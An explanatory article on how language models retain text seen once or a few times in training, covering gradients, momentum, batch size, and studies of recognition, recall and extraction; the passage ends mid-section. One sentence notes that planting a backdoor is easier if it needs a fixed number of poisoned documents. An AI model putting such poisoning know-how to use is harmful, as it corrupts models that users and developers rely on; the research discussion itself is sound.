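# How quickly a language model absorbs content it sees once or twice

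## How a language model is trained, and what counts as an exposure

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers train it by running an enormous body of text through it in portions. After each portion, they adjust the program's internal numbers, called weights, to make that portion slightly more probable. Much of the text goes through only once or a few times, and researchers in privacy, copyright and AI safety want to know what the model retains from it.

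A language model can retain a trace of a text it has seen once without being able to recite it. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, trained existing models on a few hundred new sentences. After one pass, the models gave nearly every trained sentence a higher probability than a sentence left out of training. But when given the first half of a trained sentence, they mostly failed to reproduce the second half. Orhan had tuned the training settings to favour memory, and ordinary training leaves a much weaker trace. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, found only a faint trace of exposure in sentences with fewer than about a thousand copies in the training data.

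### Tokens, loss and training steps

Take an invented sentence, "The ferry to Corrow leaves at nine." A model handles it as a string of tokens, each a word or part of a word. An unfamiliar name such as Corrow may break into two, which makes eight tokens here. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Suppose that after "The ferry to Corrow leaves at" it gives "nine" a probability of 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, and that is the token's log probability. The loss is the same number with the sign reversed, 3.0, so a low loss goes with a high probability. Over a longer text the probabilities multiply and the logarithms add:

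log p(text) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1–2) + …

Researchers usually divide by the number of tokens and report the average loss per token.

A training step is one update of the weights. The software takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each, which is the direction in which small changes to the weights would reduce the loss fastest. It then averages the gradients and moves the weights accordingly. The batch size is the number of examples in the average, and the learning rate sets how far the weights move. If the batch includes the ferry sentence, the step might raise the probability of "nine" from 0.05 to 0.06 and reduce its loss from 3.0 to 2.8. That step counts as one exposure to the sentence. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, so if the set contains the sentence once, five epochs give the model five exposures to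 it.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, describes a version with 7 billion weights that trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, or nearly 1.5 million steps. The learning rate rose to a peak of 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps and then fell to a tenth of that. In such a run, the ferry sentence would make up eight of the roughly 4 million tokens in a single step.

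This first and longest stage, on very general text, is called pretraining. Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Olmo 3's developers added a stage of 100 billion tokens between the two, which they called midtraining. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Researchers can resume training from a checkpoint with their own text added.

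The way token probabilities multiply helps explain Orhan's result. Suppose a model gives each correct token in a fifty-token passage a probability of 0.5, and training raises each to 0.6. The whole passage becomes about 9,000 times more probable, enough to stand out beside a passage that got no such increase. But its probability is still only about 8 in a trillion, so a model choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities would almost never produce it. Many tests instead take the most probable token each time, and the recitation then goes wrong as soon as an incorrect token is the most probable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, define memorisation as the model giving a training sequence an unusually high probability, and extraction as a prompt getting the model to reproduce it. Under these definitions, a model can memorise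 a sequence that no prompt reliably extracts.

### Why one epoch is not one exposure

Developers long had little reason to use a text twice. Orhan points out that OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens from a pool of roughly 500 billion, so the average text got less than one exposure, though parts of the pool got as many as 3.4. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) links the habit of using each text once to the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. Studies from the same period also reported that repeated text led to memorisation and hurt performance on new text, and developers began to delete duplicates aggressively.

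Developers are becoming more willing to repeat training text because good text is running short. Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that a token in a second epoch is worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. With up to 20 training tokens per model weight, repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs. This value is based on the loss on text outside the training set, so it measures general ability, not memory for the repeated text. The figures explain why a developer short of text might repeat it a few times but would rarely want to repeat all of it dozens of times.

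Even a run of exactly one epoch can contain several exposures to the same document. The Olmo 3 developers began with 38.7 billion web documents and cut them to 9.7 billion by removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated boilerplate. Then they put repetition back on purpose, with up to seven copies of the best web text, and called one pass through the resulting mix an epoch. Dividing the tokens in the mix by the tokens available gives the average number of exposures for each source:

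| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix | Average exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 |
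| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

Unintended copies are harder to count. Nik Khah used a public index that counts exact matches for a string of tokens in a corpus, and treated the count as a minimum because a reprint with a curly quotation mark or a line break in a different place isn't counted. Searches for a 140-word paragraph from a well-known novel typically returned zero, although the corpora certainly held many copies of the book.

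Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such near-copies contribute to memorisation. They planted 100-token sequences in a training set along with altered versions, and worked out how many exact copies would have produced the same memorisation. A version with ten tokens replaced had roughly 0.6 times the effect of an exact copy, and some lightly edited versions had as much as 0.8 times the effect. In a web corpus from which duplicate documents had already been removed, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average 3,000 more that differed in about a tenth of their tokens. At 0.6 each, these near-copies, which a search for exact matches would miss, would have the effect of 1,800 exact copies. The tests used small models, so the values for large models are uncertain.

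Paraphrases and templates also survive the clean-up, as *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes. A hundred timetable pages of the form "The ferry to … leaves at …" train a model on most of the Corrow sentence without containing it. It is less clear how much shared meaning contributes. Shilov and colleagues found that paraphrases strengthened memory for a text mainly through the tokens they shared with it. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) found that the gradients from a document and its translation point in increasingly similar directions as models become more capable. These findings may both hold if a translation pushes a strong model towards the same content but does little for its recall of the original wording. Or the result of Shilov and colleagues may not hold for larger models.

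*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading exact matching can be. The researchers collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete, deleted every exact copy from its training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40 per cent of the sequences, and the researchers found near-duplicates of every such sequence they examined. Whether a text "was in the training data" therefore depends on how similar two texts must be to count as the same. Experimenters can avoid most of this difficulty by inventing their texts or by using texts newer than the model, as Orhan did with blog posts.

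### Examples, exposures and share

The amount of data that changed a model can mean the number of different examples, the number of exposures to each one, or their share of the training set. These can vary independently. Suppose a fine-tuning set of 200 examples contains the ferry sentence once. The model gets one exposure to the sentence in one epoch and ten in ten epochs, but the sentence's share of the set stays at 0.5%. Adding 1,800 unrelated examples reduces that share to 0.05% without changing the number of exposures. If ten different wordings of the timetable replace ten copies of one sentence, the model gets ten exposures to the fact and one to each wording.

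For a whole corpus, Chai and Xiong write D = R × U, where D is the total number of training tokens, R the number of epochs and U the number of unique tokens. A run of 100 billion tokens may use 100 billion unique tokens once or 25 billion four times. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests this trade-off by comparing many epochs over 200 examples with one epoch over much larger sets, for the same number of training steps.

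Studies that seem to address the same question can differ enormously in how many times the model sees a new text and in how much of the training data that text makes up. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the pretraining of an earlier Olmo model and inserted short invented passages. In one condition, a passage appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, each time in one of the 2,048 sequences in a batch. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, gave a new text one of the eight places in a batch for 20 to 40 consecutive batches. Their text had two to four times as many exposures and, while the insertions lasted, made up about 25,000 times as large a share of the training data. Neither of these conditions measures the effect of a single exposure, which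 Chang and colleagues tested separately.

Chai and Xiong found that replaying sections of a corpus back to back gave a worse model than spreading the same repeats out. Planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input, is far easier if it takes a fixed number of documents than if it takes a fixed share of several trillion tokens.

### Five kinds of evidence that a model has learned something

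The weakest evidence is a rise in log probability. Chang and colleagues tracked the log probability of the phrase "Zorgon's leadership" at the end of a sentence from one of their passages, which describes a fictional government of Mars. Any increase counts, even if the phrase remains very improbable.

Recognition requires the model to give the trained text a higher probability than a comparable text it did not train on. In one of Orhan's pairs, the trained sentence refers to having "no obligation" to give money away, and the untrained sentence has "no duty" instead. As Nik Khah warns, an author's own word tends to suit a sentence better than a substitute, so a model might give the original a higher probability even with no exposure to it. Cooper and colleagues call for comparison texts of the same source, format and length. Orhan also ran a version that randomly assigned whole sentences to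 the trained and untrained groups, which addresses the problem more directly.

In a recall test, the model is given the beginning of a text and has to produce the rest. For example, one of the blog sentences that Orhan used begins by saying that a slogan horrifies opponents of immigration. If the prompt stopped there, the correct continuation would be that "the undecided are usually mildly intrigued". Success is good evidence that the model remembers the text only when the continuation is hard to guess. A model can continue a list of Roman numerals without having trained on that list, and it can copy a sentence that is already in the prompt.

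A model can recite a sentence and still be unable to use the fact it states, so a stronger test is to reword the fact. Chang and colleagues paraphrased their Mars sentence, replacing about half of its words but keeping the phrase at the end. They also wrote probes that require combining several sentences of the passage, and scored both kinds of test by log probability too. A rise in log probability on these tests suggests that the model learned more than the exact wording, but doesn't show that it can answer a question correctly.

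The strongest evidence that a model has absorbed a text is changed behaviour on inputs the text did not cover. This change can occur without recall of the text, and it may be unwanted. Sun and colleagues trained a model on a fanciful passage about hurricanes that associates joy with the colour vermilion. They then prompted it to complete a sentence about the colour of polluted water, and it wrote that the water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion.

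## What a single training step does to a model

A training step on the ferry sentence changes weights that the model also uses for every other text. The effect on a given text depends on how far the weights move and whether the direction matters for that text. For a small step, a short formula approximates this effect well.

### The first-order formula

Write ℓ(a) for the log probability that the model gives text a. Write g(a) for the gradient of that text, a list with one entry per weight, each showing how fast ℓ(a) rises as the weight increases. If a step changes the weights by small amounts Δθ, then

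change in ℓ(a) ≈ g(a) · Δθ

The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. In the simplest training method, Δθ is the learning rate η times the average gradient of the B texts in the batch, so

change in ℓ(a) ≈ η × g(a) · [g(b₁) + g(b₂) + … + g(b_B)] / B

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) gives the same expression with a minus sign, because it uses the gradient of the loss.

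For example, a model might have two weights, a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch of two texts. The gradient is (3, 1) for the ferry sentence and (2, −1) for the other text. The ferry sentence's gradient has an inner product of 10 with itself and 5 with the other gradient. Multiplying the average, 7.5, by the learning rate gives a rise of 0.075 in the ferry sentence's log probability, which makes the sentence about 8% more probable. If the other text's gradient were (−2, 1), the rise would be only 0.025.

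The inner product of a text's gradient with itself can't be negative, so a text's presence in the batch always pushes its own log probability up. The other texts in the batch can push it up or down. For example, training on "The ferry to Corrow leaves at ten" would raise the probability of most of the ferry sentence but lower the probability of its last word.

The formula is first-order, so it leaves out terms that grow with the square of the learning rate. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, argues that these terms matter little over one or a few steps at a small learning rate, though they may matter over a long training run.

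### Separating surprise from similarity

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the inner product into parts that are easier to interpret. A model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If the model trains on text u, the change in its log probabilities for text o is

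change in log p(o) ≈ −η × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u)

G is the model's prediction minus the correct answer. If the correct token is "nine" and the model gives it a probability of 0.05, the entry for "nine" is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95, and the entry for every other token is its probability. Because the formula has a minus sign in front, the step raises the logit for "nine" and lowers the others. K measures how similar the two texts are for the model, using inner products between the gradients of their logits. A accounts for probabilities having to add up to one, so raising every logit by the same amount would change no probability. For a text of many tokens, the formula adds up the contributions from every position.

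Surprising tokens therefore get larger gradients. A token at probability 0.99 has an entry of only −0.01 in G and adds little to the step, however often it appears. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern when they fine-tuned models on invented job applications. Each applicant had a portal number computed by a rule from details in the application. When the rule was easy, the model learned it within a few epochs, and it had memorised almost none of the numbers when its loss on new applications was lowest. When the rule was too hard to learn, the numbers stayed surprising, and the model began to associate each one with its applicant's name.

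K explains why predictions for texts with similar gradients change together. In a test on handwritten digits, Ren found that one step on a "4" changed the model's predictions for a "9" much more than for a "0". Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models*, measured a similar effect in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For each of 2,000 passages of 256 tokens, they restored the same checkpoint, took one training step of fixed length on the passage, and measured the loss on ten groups of passages with related meanings. The loss generally fell more when the training passage was closer in meaning to the group, and the most similar fifth of the passages accounted for about a third of the improvement specific to each group. Because every step had the same length, the differences came from the step's direction, not from how surprising the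 passage was.

In Ren's fine-tuning experiments, the two parts worked against each other over time. The models had between 410 million and 2.8 billion weights, and trained on 5,000 prompts with good responses. Rewordings of a trained response became more probable at first and less probable later, while scrambled versions became steadily less probable. Ren explains that training on a response also raises the probability of similar responses while the model still predicts the trained one poorly. Once the model predicts it well, this effect fades, and the similar responses lose probability to it. Ren judged similarity by wording and meaning, so the results fit the theory but don't measure K directly. The same mechanism can also change how a model responds to prompts with little apparent connection to the trained text.

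### Momentum and the delayed peak

Developers rarely use the simplest method. A common choice is AdamW, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into changes to the weights) that moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients. This averaging is called momentum. In its usual form, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the current gradient (Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier, 2024, *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*).

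The ferry sentence then contributes 10% of its gradient to the first step, 9% to the next and 8.1% to the one after, even though it appears in only one batch. About half of its contribution arrives within six steps, and the average delay is nine steps. The sentence's log probability keeps rising until the remaining contributions are too small to outweigh the effects of other batches.

Chang and colleagues measured the effect of an exposure by looking for the highest log probability in the 50 steps after it. By the end of those steps, only about 0.5% of the gradient's original weight remains in the optimizer's moving average. A test immediately after the first step would have missed most of the gain. Later training gradually reduces the gain, though Xu and colleagues could still detect the effect of one inserted batch after 5,000 steps.

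### Batch size and learning rate

In the first-order formula, a text's own contribution is proportional to η / B, the learning rate divided by the batch size. When Chang and colleagues reduced the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure produced a larger immediate gain, but the model also forgot faster. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model learned properties of invented things. The researchers raised the batch size from 32 to 1,024 sequences but kept the number of invented sequences per batch the same, so these fell to around 0.1% of the data and had less influence on each step. The model still memorised stated properties better than it extended them to related things.

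AdamW reduces the effect of batch size on how much one text contributes to a step. It divides each entry of the running average by the typical recent size of that entry's gradient. In a large batch, random differences between texts partly cancel, so the typical gradient is smaller and AdamW scales the step up more. If those random differences dominate, one text's contribution falls with the square root of the batch size. Increasing the batch size from 8 to 2,048 would then reduce the contribution by a factor of 16, compared with 256 under the simplest method.

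Developers also tend to lower the learning rate when they use smaller batches, as *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) notes. In the simplest method, lowering both in the same proportion leaves their ratio, η / B, unchanged and removes the advantage of the small batch.

### Why output changes suddenly

A toy case shows how a steady effect on log probability can produce an abrupt change in what a model writes. Suppose the probability of the correct next token, p, starts at 0.001. Each exposure adds 1 − p to the token's logit, the other logits stay fixed, and nothing is forgotten. The 1 − p comes from G, with the learning rate and similarity together set to 1.

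A logit increase of about 1 multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by about 2.7. The first exposure therefore lifts the probability from 0.001 to 0.0027. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Exposures | Probability of the token | Log probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| 1 | 0.0027 | −5.91 |
| 2 | 0.0073 | −4.92 |
| 3 | 0.019 | −3.94 |
| 4 | 0.050 | −2.99 |
| 5 | 0.12 | −2.12 |
| 6 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
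| 7 | 0.41 | −0.89 |
| 8 | 0.56 | −0.58 |

The token's log probability rises by almost exactly 1 with each of the first three exposures, and by slightly less with the fourth. But someone reading the model's output would notice almost no change, because after three exposures the token still appears only about once in 50 attempts. If the model always writes its most probable token, and one other token has all the remaining probability, the output first becomes correct at the eighth exposure. It becomes correct sooner if the remaining probability is spread over many tokens.

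The eighth exposure raises the token's log probability less than the first did. It changes the output only because the earlier exposures had already brought the token close to the threshold. Someone who tested only the output might conclude that the model learned nothing from the first seven exposures and everything from the eighth.

The number of exposures needed is roughly inversely proportional to the step size. If each exposure adds a tenth as much to the logit, the token needs about 79 exposures for its probability to pass one half. Real training follows this pattern less closely because many tokens share the same weights and updates from other batches interfere.

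### The fast.ai curves

Howard and Whitaker (2023) noticed what looked like memory after a single exposure when they fine-tuned a model for three epochs on multiple-choice science questions. They described the result in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, published on the website of the teaching group fast.ai. The training loss dropped suddenly from 0.8 to 0.5 as the second epoch began, and from 0.5 to below 0.2 as the third began, but it hardly fell within either epoch. The typical probability of a correct prediction therefore rose from about 0.45 to 0.61, and then to more than 0.82.

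If the model remembers each question, that would explain the steps in the loss curve. Training software normally calculates the loss on a batch before it updates the weights, so throughout the first epoch the curve shows the loss on questions the model hasn't yet trained on. The effect of an earlier exposure first appears at the start of the second epoch.

Howard and Whitaker first suspected a bug, but other developers reported the same pattern with different training software. They then varied the learning rate within each epoch, raising it over the first tenth and gradually lowering it afterwards, and kept the questions in the same order. In the second epoch, the loss stayed high on the earliest batches, which had a low learning rate in the first epoch. It fell sharply on batches that had a high rate, and rose again towards the end, where the rate had been low. General improvement at the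 task would have lowered the loss on all the batches. A falling learning rate also tends to reduce the training loss, so the rise at the end is hard to explain unless the model had memorized particular batches.

Follow-up runs in Weights & Biases' *Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example?* reproduced the sudden drops in training loss with Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, and 5,000 coding examples in batches of eight. The runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. At the higher of two learning rates, the loss on unseen examples worsened almost as soon as the data began to repeat. At the lower rate, it did not worsen much until the third pass through the data. A comparison run that used 15,000 examples once each showed no sudden drops, which linked them to repetition. None of the runs varied the batch size.

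### Is this overfitting?

Overfitting means that a model improves on its training examples in ways that don't carry over to new ones. The drops in training loss fit that description, since the loss on new examples did not fall with them. But a model can overfit without getting worse at its task. In one of Howard and Whitaker's runs, the model's ranking of answers to unseen questions kept improving while its loss on them rose. The loss rose because the model had become too confident, and loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

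Overfitting starts before the loss on new examples begins to rise. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues split a dataset in two, trained one model on each half, and compared the log probabilities that the two models gave to the same private details. This comparison cancels out whatever both models could learn from their own halves. Some memorisation was already present when the loss on new examples reached its lowest point, and it kept growing until the models had trained for roughly ten times as many epochs. It was stronger with higher learning rates and smaller datasets.

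Overfitting is therefore a fair name for the fast.ai result, but it doesn't explain why one exposure was enough. Part of the reason is that, by the first-order formula, every exposure raises a text's own log probability, and a small batch with a high learning rate makes the rise large enough to see on a graph. Howard and Whitaker suggest that pretraining also leaves a model in a region where the loss changes smoothly, so that even large steps have the effect the gradient predicts, but they did not test this. The curves also don't show whether the model could recite a question.

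### Changing the training objective

The size of a text's gradient also depends on the loss function, which developers can change. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) mixed the usual loss with a second one that divides all the logits by 0.1 before converting them into probabilities, which makes the differences between them ten times larger. If the correct token's logit is below another token's, the second loss pushes it up with up to ten times the usual force. If it is well above the others, the push almost vanishes. A setting called α controls the second loss's share of the mix.

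Zhang and Emami measured the loss on the end of texts that occurred exactly once in the training data. It was 3.42 with ordinary training, 3.18 with the new objective at α = 0.3, and 2.94 at α = 0.6. They take this as evidence that the objective strengthens memory even for a single exposure, but they give no matching losses for unseen texts, so the improvement may partly reflect better prediction in general. In another of their tests, the advantage of seen over unseen texts shrank as α rose to 1. They interpret this as stronger memorisation, but a smaller advantage would ordinarily suggest weaker memory for the seen texts. Their multiple-choice tests are more persuasive, because accuracy rose on questions that the model had trained on repeatedly and barely changed on the rest.

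### Why one exposure does more in fine-tuning

Each example in the Llama 2 fine-tuning runs was one of eight in its batch, while each passage in Chang and colleagues' main pretraining runs was one of 2,048. With the same learning rate and gradients, the simplest training method would give the fine-tuning example 256 times as much influence on its step. If one fine-tuning exposure adds 1 − p to the logit in the toy case, the token's probability passes one half after eight exposures. In pretraining, this would take about 2,000 exposures, or about 125 if AdamW reduces the difference in influence to a factor of 16.

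A lower learning rate can shrink this gap. Zhang and Emami trained at 0.00005, a sixth of the peak rate in Olmo 3's pretraining. But many fine-tuning runs calculate the loss only on the answer, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did with their job applications. A short answer then makes up a much larger share of the average loss than it would as a few tokens in a long document.

Fine-tuning runs are also short, so fewer later steps can weaken what the model learned from an example. This helps retention most for examples near the end of the run, unless the learning rate has by then fallen so low that the model learns little from them. This happened with the last batches in Howard and Whitaker's first epoch.

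## Recognising a text and reciting it after one to three exposures

Orhan measured recognition and recall on the same sentences, and controlled how often each model saw them. The experiments used 19 models from four families, with 125 million to 13 billion weights. Each model trained on 600 of the blog sentences, and one pass over the set counted as one exposure to each sentence. For the recognition test, Orhan paired every trained sentence with an unseen one, called a foil, so guessing would score 50%.

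### Recognition after one exposure

Orhan ran this test in six versions. In the first three, the foil was an unrelated sentence, a paraphrase of the trained sentence, or the trained sentence with one word replaced by a synonym. In the other three, the models trained on nonsense. Two of these used lists of 25 random words from *Moby Dick*, with either other such lists or normal sentences as foils. The last used sentences with the words and letters shuffled, with the original sentences as foils.

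After one exposure, almost every model scored very highly in all six versions. Paraphrases and one-word substitutions were somewhat harder than unrelated sentences, but the models still recognised the wording they had trained on, so they had retained more than the general meaning. After two exposures, recognition was close to perfect in every case.

The comparison between random words and normal sentences is ambiguous on its own. Before training, the models gave normal sentences the higher probability, and a single exposure to the word lists reversed this. But training also made normal sentences less probable, so it may have raised the probability of random words in general. The models did well too when both options were lists of random words, which rules out that explanation, because a general shift would affect both lists equally.

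The 600-sentence figure comes from psychologist Roger Shepard's 1967 experiment on human memory. Every model easily beat Orhan's estimate of human accuracy in that experiment. Orhan did not have Shepard's sentences, which were shorter and simpler than those the models saw, so the human task was if anything easier. However, Orhan searched for the learning rate and batch size that gave the best memory in each experiment, using about 20,000 runs in total, while Shepard's participants had no comparable tuning. Many learning rates worked about equally well as long as the batch size changed with them, as expected from the ratio η / B.

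### Recall after two or three

Orhan prompted the model with the first half of a sentence, then scored recall by how much the prompt plus the model's continuation overlapped with the whole sentence. Because the score included the prompt, a completely wrong continuation scored about 0.5 and a perfect one scored 1.

After one exposure, no model's average recall was close to perfect. After two, the best models, mostly the larger ones, recalled normal sentences very well but were still near chance on nonsense. After three, most models recalled normal sentences almost perfectly, and the best did well even on random words and shuffled letters.

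After GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, had seen the test material three times, Orhan continued training it on sentences from news articles. Recall of the blog sentences dropped steeply over about ten updates and then declined slowly. After 100,000 updates it was still above chance, and the model recalled some sentences almost perfectly. Recall of the random word lists fell to chance within about ten updates, but the model could still tell those lists from ones it had never seen.

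### One exposure in conditions closer to pretraining

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested recitation in something closer to an ordinary pretraining run. They used Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the checkpoints and the training data in its original order. They continued training two copies of one checkpoint, a control model on the original data and a treatment model on the same data with new sequences inserted. If only the treatment model can recite a sequence, the insertion is very likely the reason.

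In the single-exposure test, a 224-token text was in the first batch, and the model trained for 200 steps. Every ten steps, the model was prompted with pieces of the text, and the longest stretch it continued correctly was recorded. The test was repeated with 16 texts, all newer than Pythia's training data, and with shuffled versions of them.

With a batch size of 128, the model with 6.9 billion weights recited at most about 12 tokens of the normal texts, about the length of a phrase, and about 5 tokens of the shuffled ones. Smaller batches led to longer recitations of the normal texts but made no difference for the shuffled ones. Recitation peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, a delay Huang and colleagues attribute to momentum.

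These conditions favoured memorisation more than Pythia's actual pretraining did. The learning rate was about twice the one Pythia's developers used at that point in training. The text made up 1/128 of its batch, or 0.8%, but would have made up only about 0.01% of a real Pythia batch, which has 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each. The optimizer also started afresh, which Huang and colleagues say gives the first few batches too much influence, and the text was in the first batch. They conclude that a model of under 6.9 billion weights is extremely unlikely to recite an arbitrary text after one exposure in pretraining. Their results come from 16 texts and one family of models, so they are weak evidence about much larger models.

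### Texts that only look memorised

Researchers do find passages that a model can recite and that seem to occur only once in its training data. Huang and colleagues looked for such cases among sequences that the 6.9-billion-weight model could recite. About 94% of these occurred at least once in every 5 million training sequences, or roughly 20 times in the whole corpus. They read through the remaining 6% and found four patterns:

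| Pattern | Share of the rare cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Program code that follows a standard form, with the variable's name already in the prompt |
| Variation | 21% | A psalm or court rule with unusual spacing or numbering |
| Induction | 17% | Rows of numbers that go up by one |
| Composition | 8% | Medical abbreviations followed by the terms they stand for |

In the examples Huang and colleagues give, a checkpoint from before the model reached the text could already produce it, or something very close to it. The model had memorised the psalm from other copies that an exact search missed, and it could use the prompt to work out how the rows of numbers continued.

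Other experiments support this explanation. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated Liu and colleagues' deletion test on 1,000 sequences that a model with 1 billion weights could recite. A model trained without those sequences still completed a significant share of them. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that a model with extra training on a set of Python functions completed 1.6% of them almost word for word, compared with 1.2% for a reference model without that training. Most of the apparent memorisation therefore did not come from the extra training.

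The same mixture occurs within single passages. Huang and colleagues examined 2,000 tokens from sequences that a small treatment model could recite and found that the control model also predicted about a quarter of those tokens correctly.

### Much likelier, but still not recited

Suppose one exposure raises the log probability of every token in a 50-token text by 0.1. The gains add up to 5, so the whole text becomes about 148 times more likely (e⁵). But each token becomes only about 1.1 times more likely (e⁰·¹). If the correct token rises from 0.30 to 0.33 and a wrong one falls from 0.40 to 0.38, the model still outputs the wrong one. The output changes only at positions where the correct token was already a close second, and if there are no such positions, it stays the same.

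A gain of 0.1 may not be enough for reliable recognition, because some sentences are much easier to predict than others. Suppose the average log probability per token varies between sentences in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. A gain of 0.1 would then raise accuracy against unrelated foils from 50% to only about 56%, and reaching 98% would take a gain of about 1.5. This variation between sentences is one reason membership inference (testing whether a given text was in the training data) is difficult for text seen once in pretraining. The calculation also suggests that Orhan's tuned settings produced gains far larger than 0.1 per token.

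The two studies are compatible because recognition only requires a trained text's probability to rise enough relative to its foil's, while recitation requires the model to rank the correct token first at every position.

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, provide a real example of the gap. They trained models from scratch on 83 billion tokens, mostly web pages, with book excerpts that appeared between 1 and 128 times. They then gave the models 500 tokens of an excerpt and compared the next 500 with the original. They also measured perplexity, which is 1 divided by the typical probability of a correct token. The results for the model with 8 billion weights were:

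| Exposures | Perplexity | Typical probability of a correct token | Longest exact match, as a share of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1 | 0.06 | 0.9% |
| 8 | 3.43 | 0.29 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 1.023 | 0.98 | 86% |
| 128 | 1.012 | 0.99 | 95% |

Between one exposure and eight, the log probability rose by about 1.5 per token, 15 times the gain in the invented example, but the longest match barely grew. This is partly because perplexity is calculated given the correct text up to each token, whereas a model writing its own continuation has to build on its mistakes.

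Xu and colleagues found an even wider gap when they placed the repeated text 4,000 tokens into each training sequence, after unrelated text that varied. Perplexity was 82 after one exposure and 3.6 after 128, yet the model's continuations overlapped with the original no more than unrelated texts do.

Researchers can detect some of this hidden memory by measuring the probability of the correct continuation instead of checking a single output. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that tests based on the most probable token miss a large amount of extraction that probability-based tests find.

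Exact matching also makes progress during training look more sudden than it is. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed passages that Pythia could recite by the end of its training. After 10,000 steps, the 1-billion-weight model already chose the correct token more than 80% of the time. At 80% accuracy, if errors were independent, it would get 32 tokens in a row right less than once in a thousand attempts. The test is also fragile. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10 to 20% of the recitations listed in an earlier study of the same models, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computer set-ups.

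### How recitation grows with the number of copies

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) made the best-known measurement of this relationship in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They tested GPT-Neo models on passages with 2 to about 900 copies, and called a passage extractable if the model recited its last 50 tokens exactly when given the rest. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), researchers still commonly use 50-token continuations, usually with a 50-token prompt.

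Each doubling of the number of copies added about the same number of percentage points to the share of extractable passages. The models rarely recited passages that had only a few copies. To check that the completions weren't just good guesses, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Longer prompts also increased recitation. The largest GPT-Neo model recited 33% of passages from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt.

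But passages with many copies differ from passages with few in other ways. In a different family of models, Carlini and colleagues found that passages with about 140 copies were easier to complete than passages with 159 to 196. The passages with about 140 copies consisted mostly of blank space. Later experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing how many times the model sees each text.

Xu and colleagues used 500 book excerpts for each number of exposures. With fewer than eight exposures, no model recited 50 tokens from any excerpt. With eight, only the 8-billion-weight model did, for two excerpts. With 128, it recited 8,000 tokens without an error from 248 of the 500 excerpts.

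von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, asked whether the relationship depends on how the model reads the text. In fill-in-the-middle training, the software cuts a document at two random points and moves the middle part to the end, so the model learns to fill a gap using the text on both sides. They trained two models with 3 billion weights on the same material, one in this way and one from left to right. Each of 12 groups contained 2,810 book excerpts, which the models saw between 1 and 128 times. They had already discarded excerpts that looked familiar to a model trained only on web pages.

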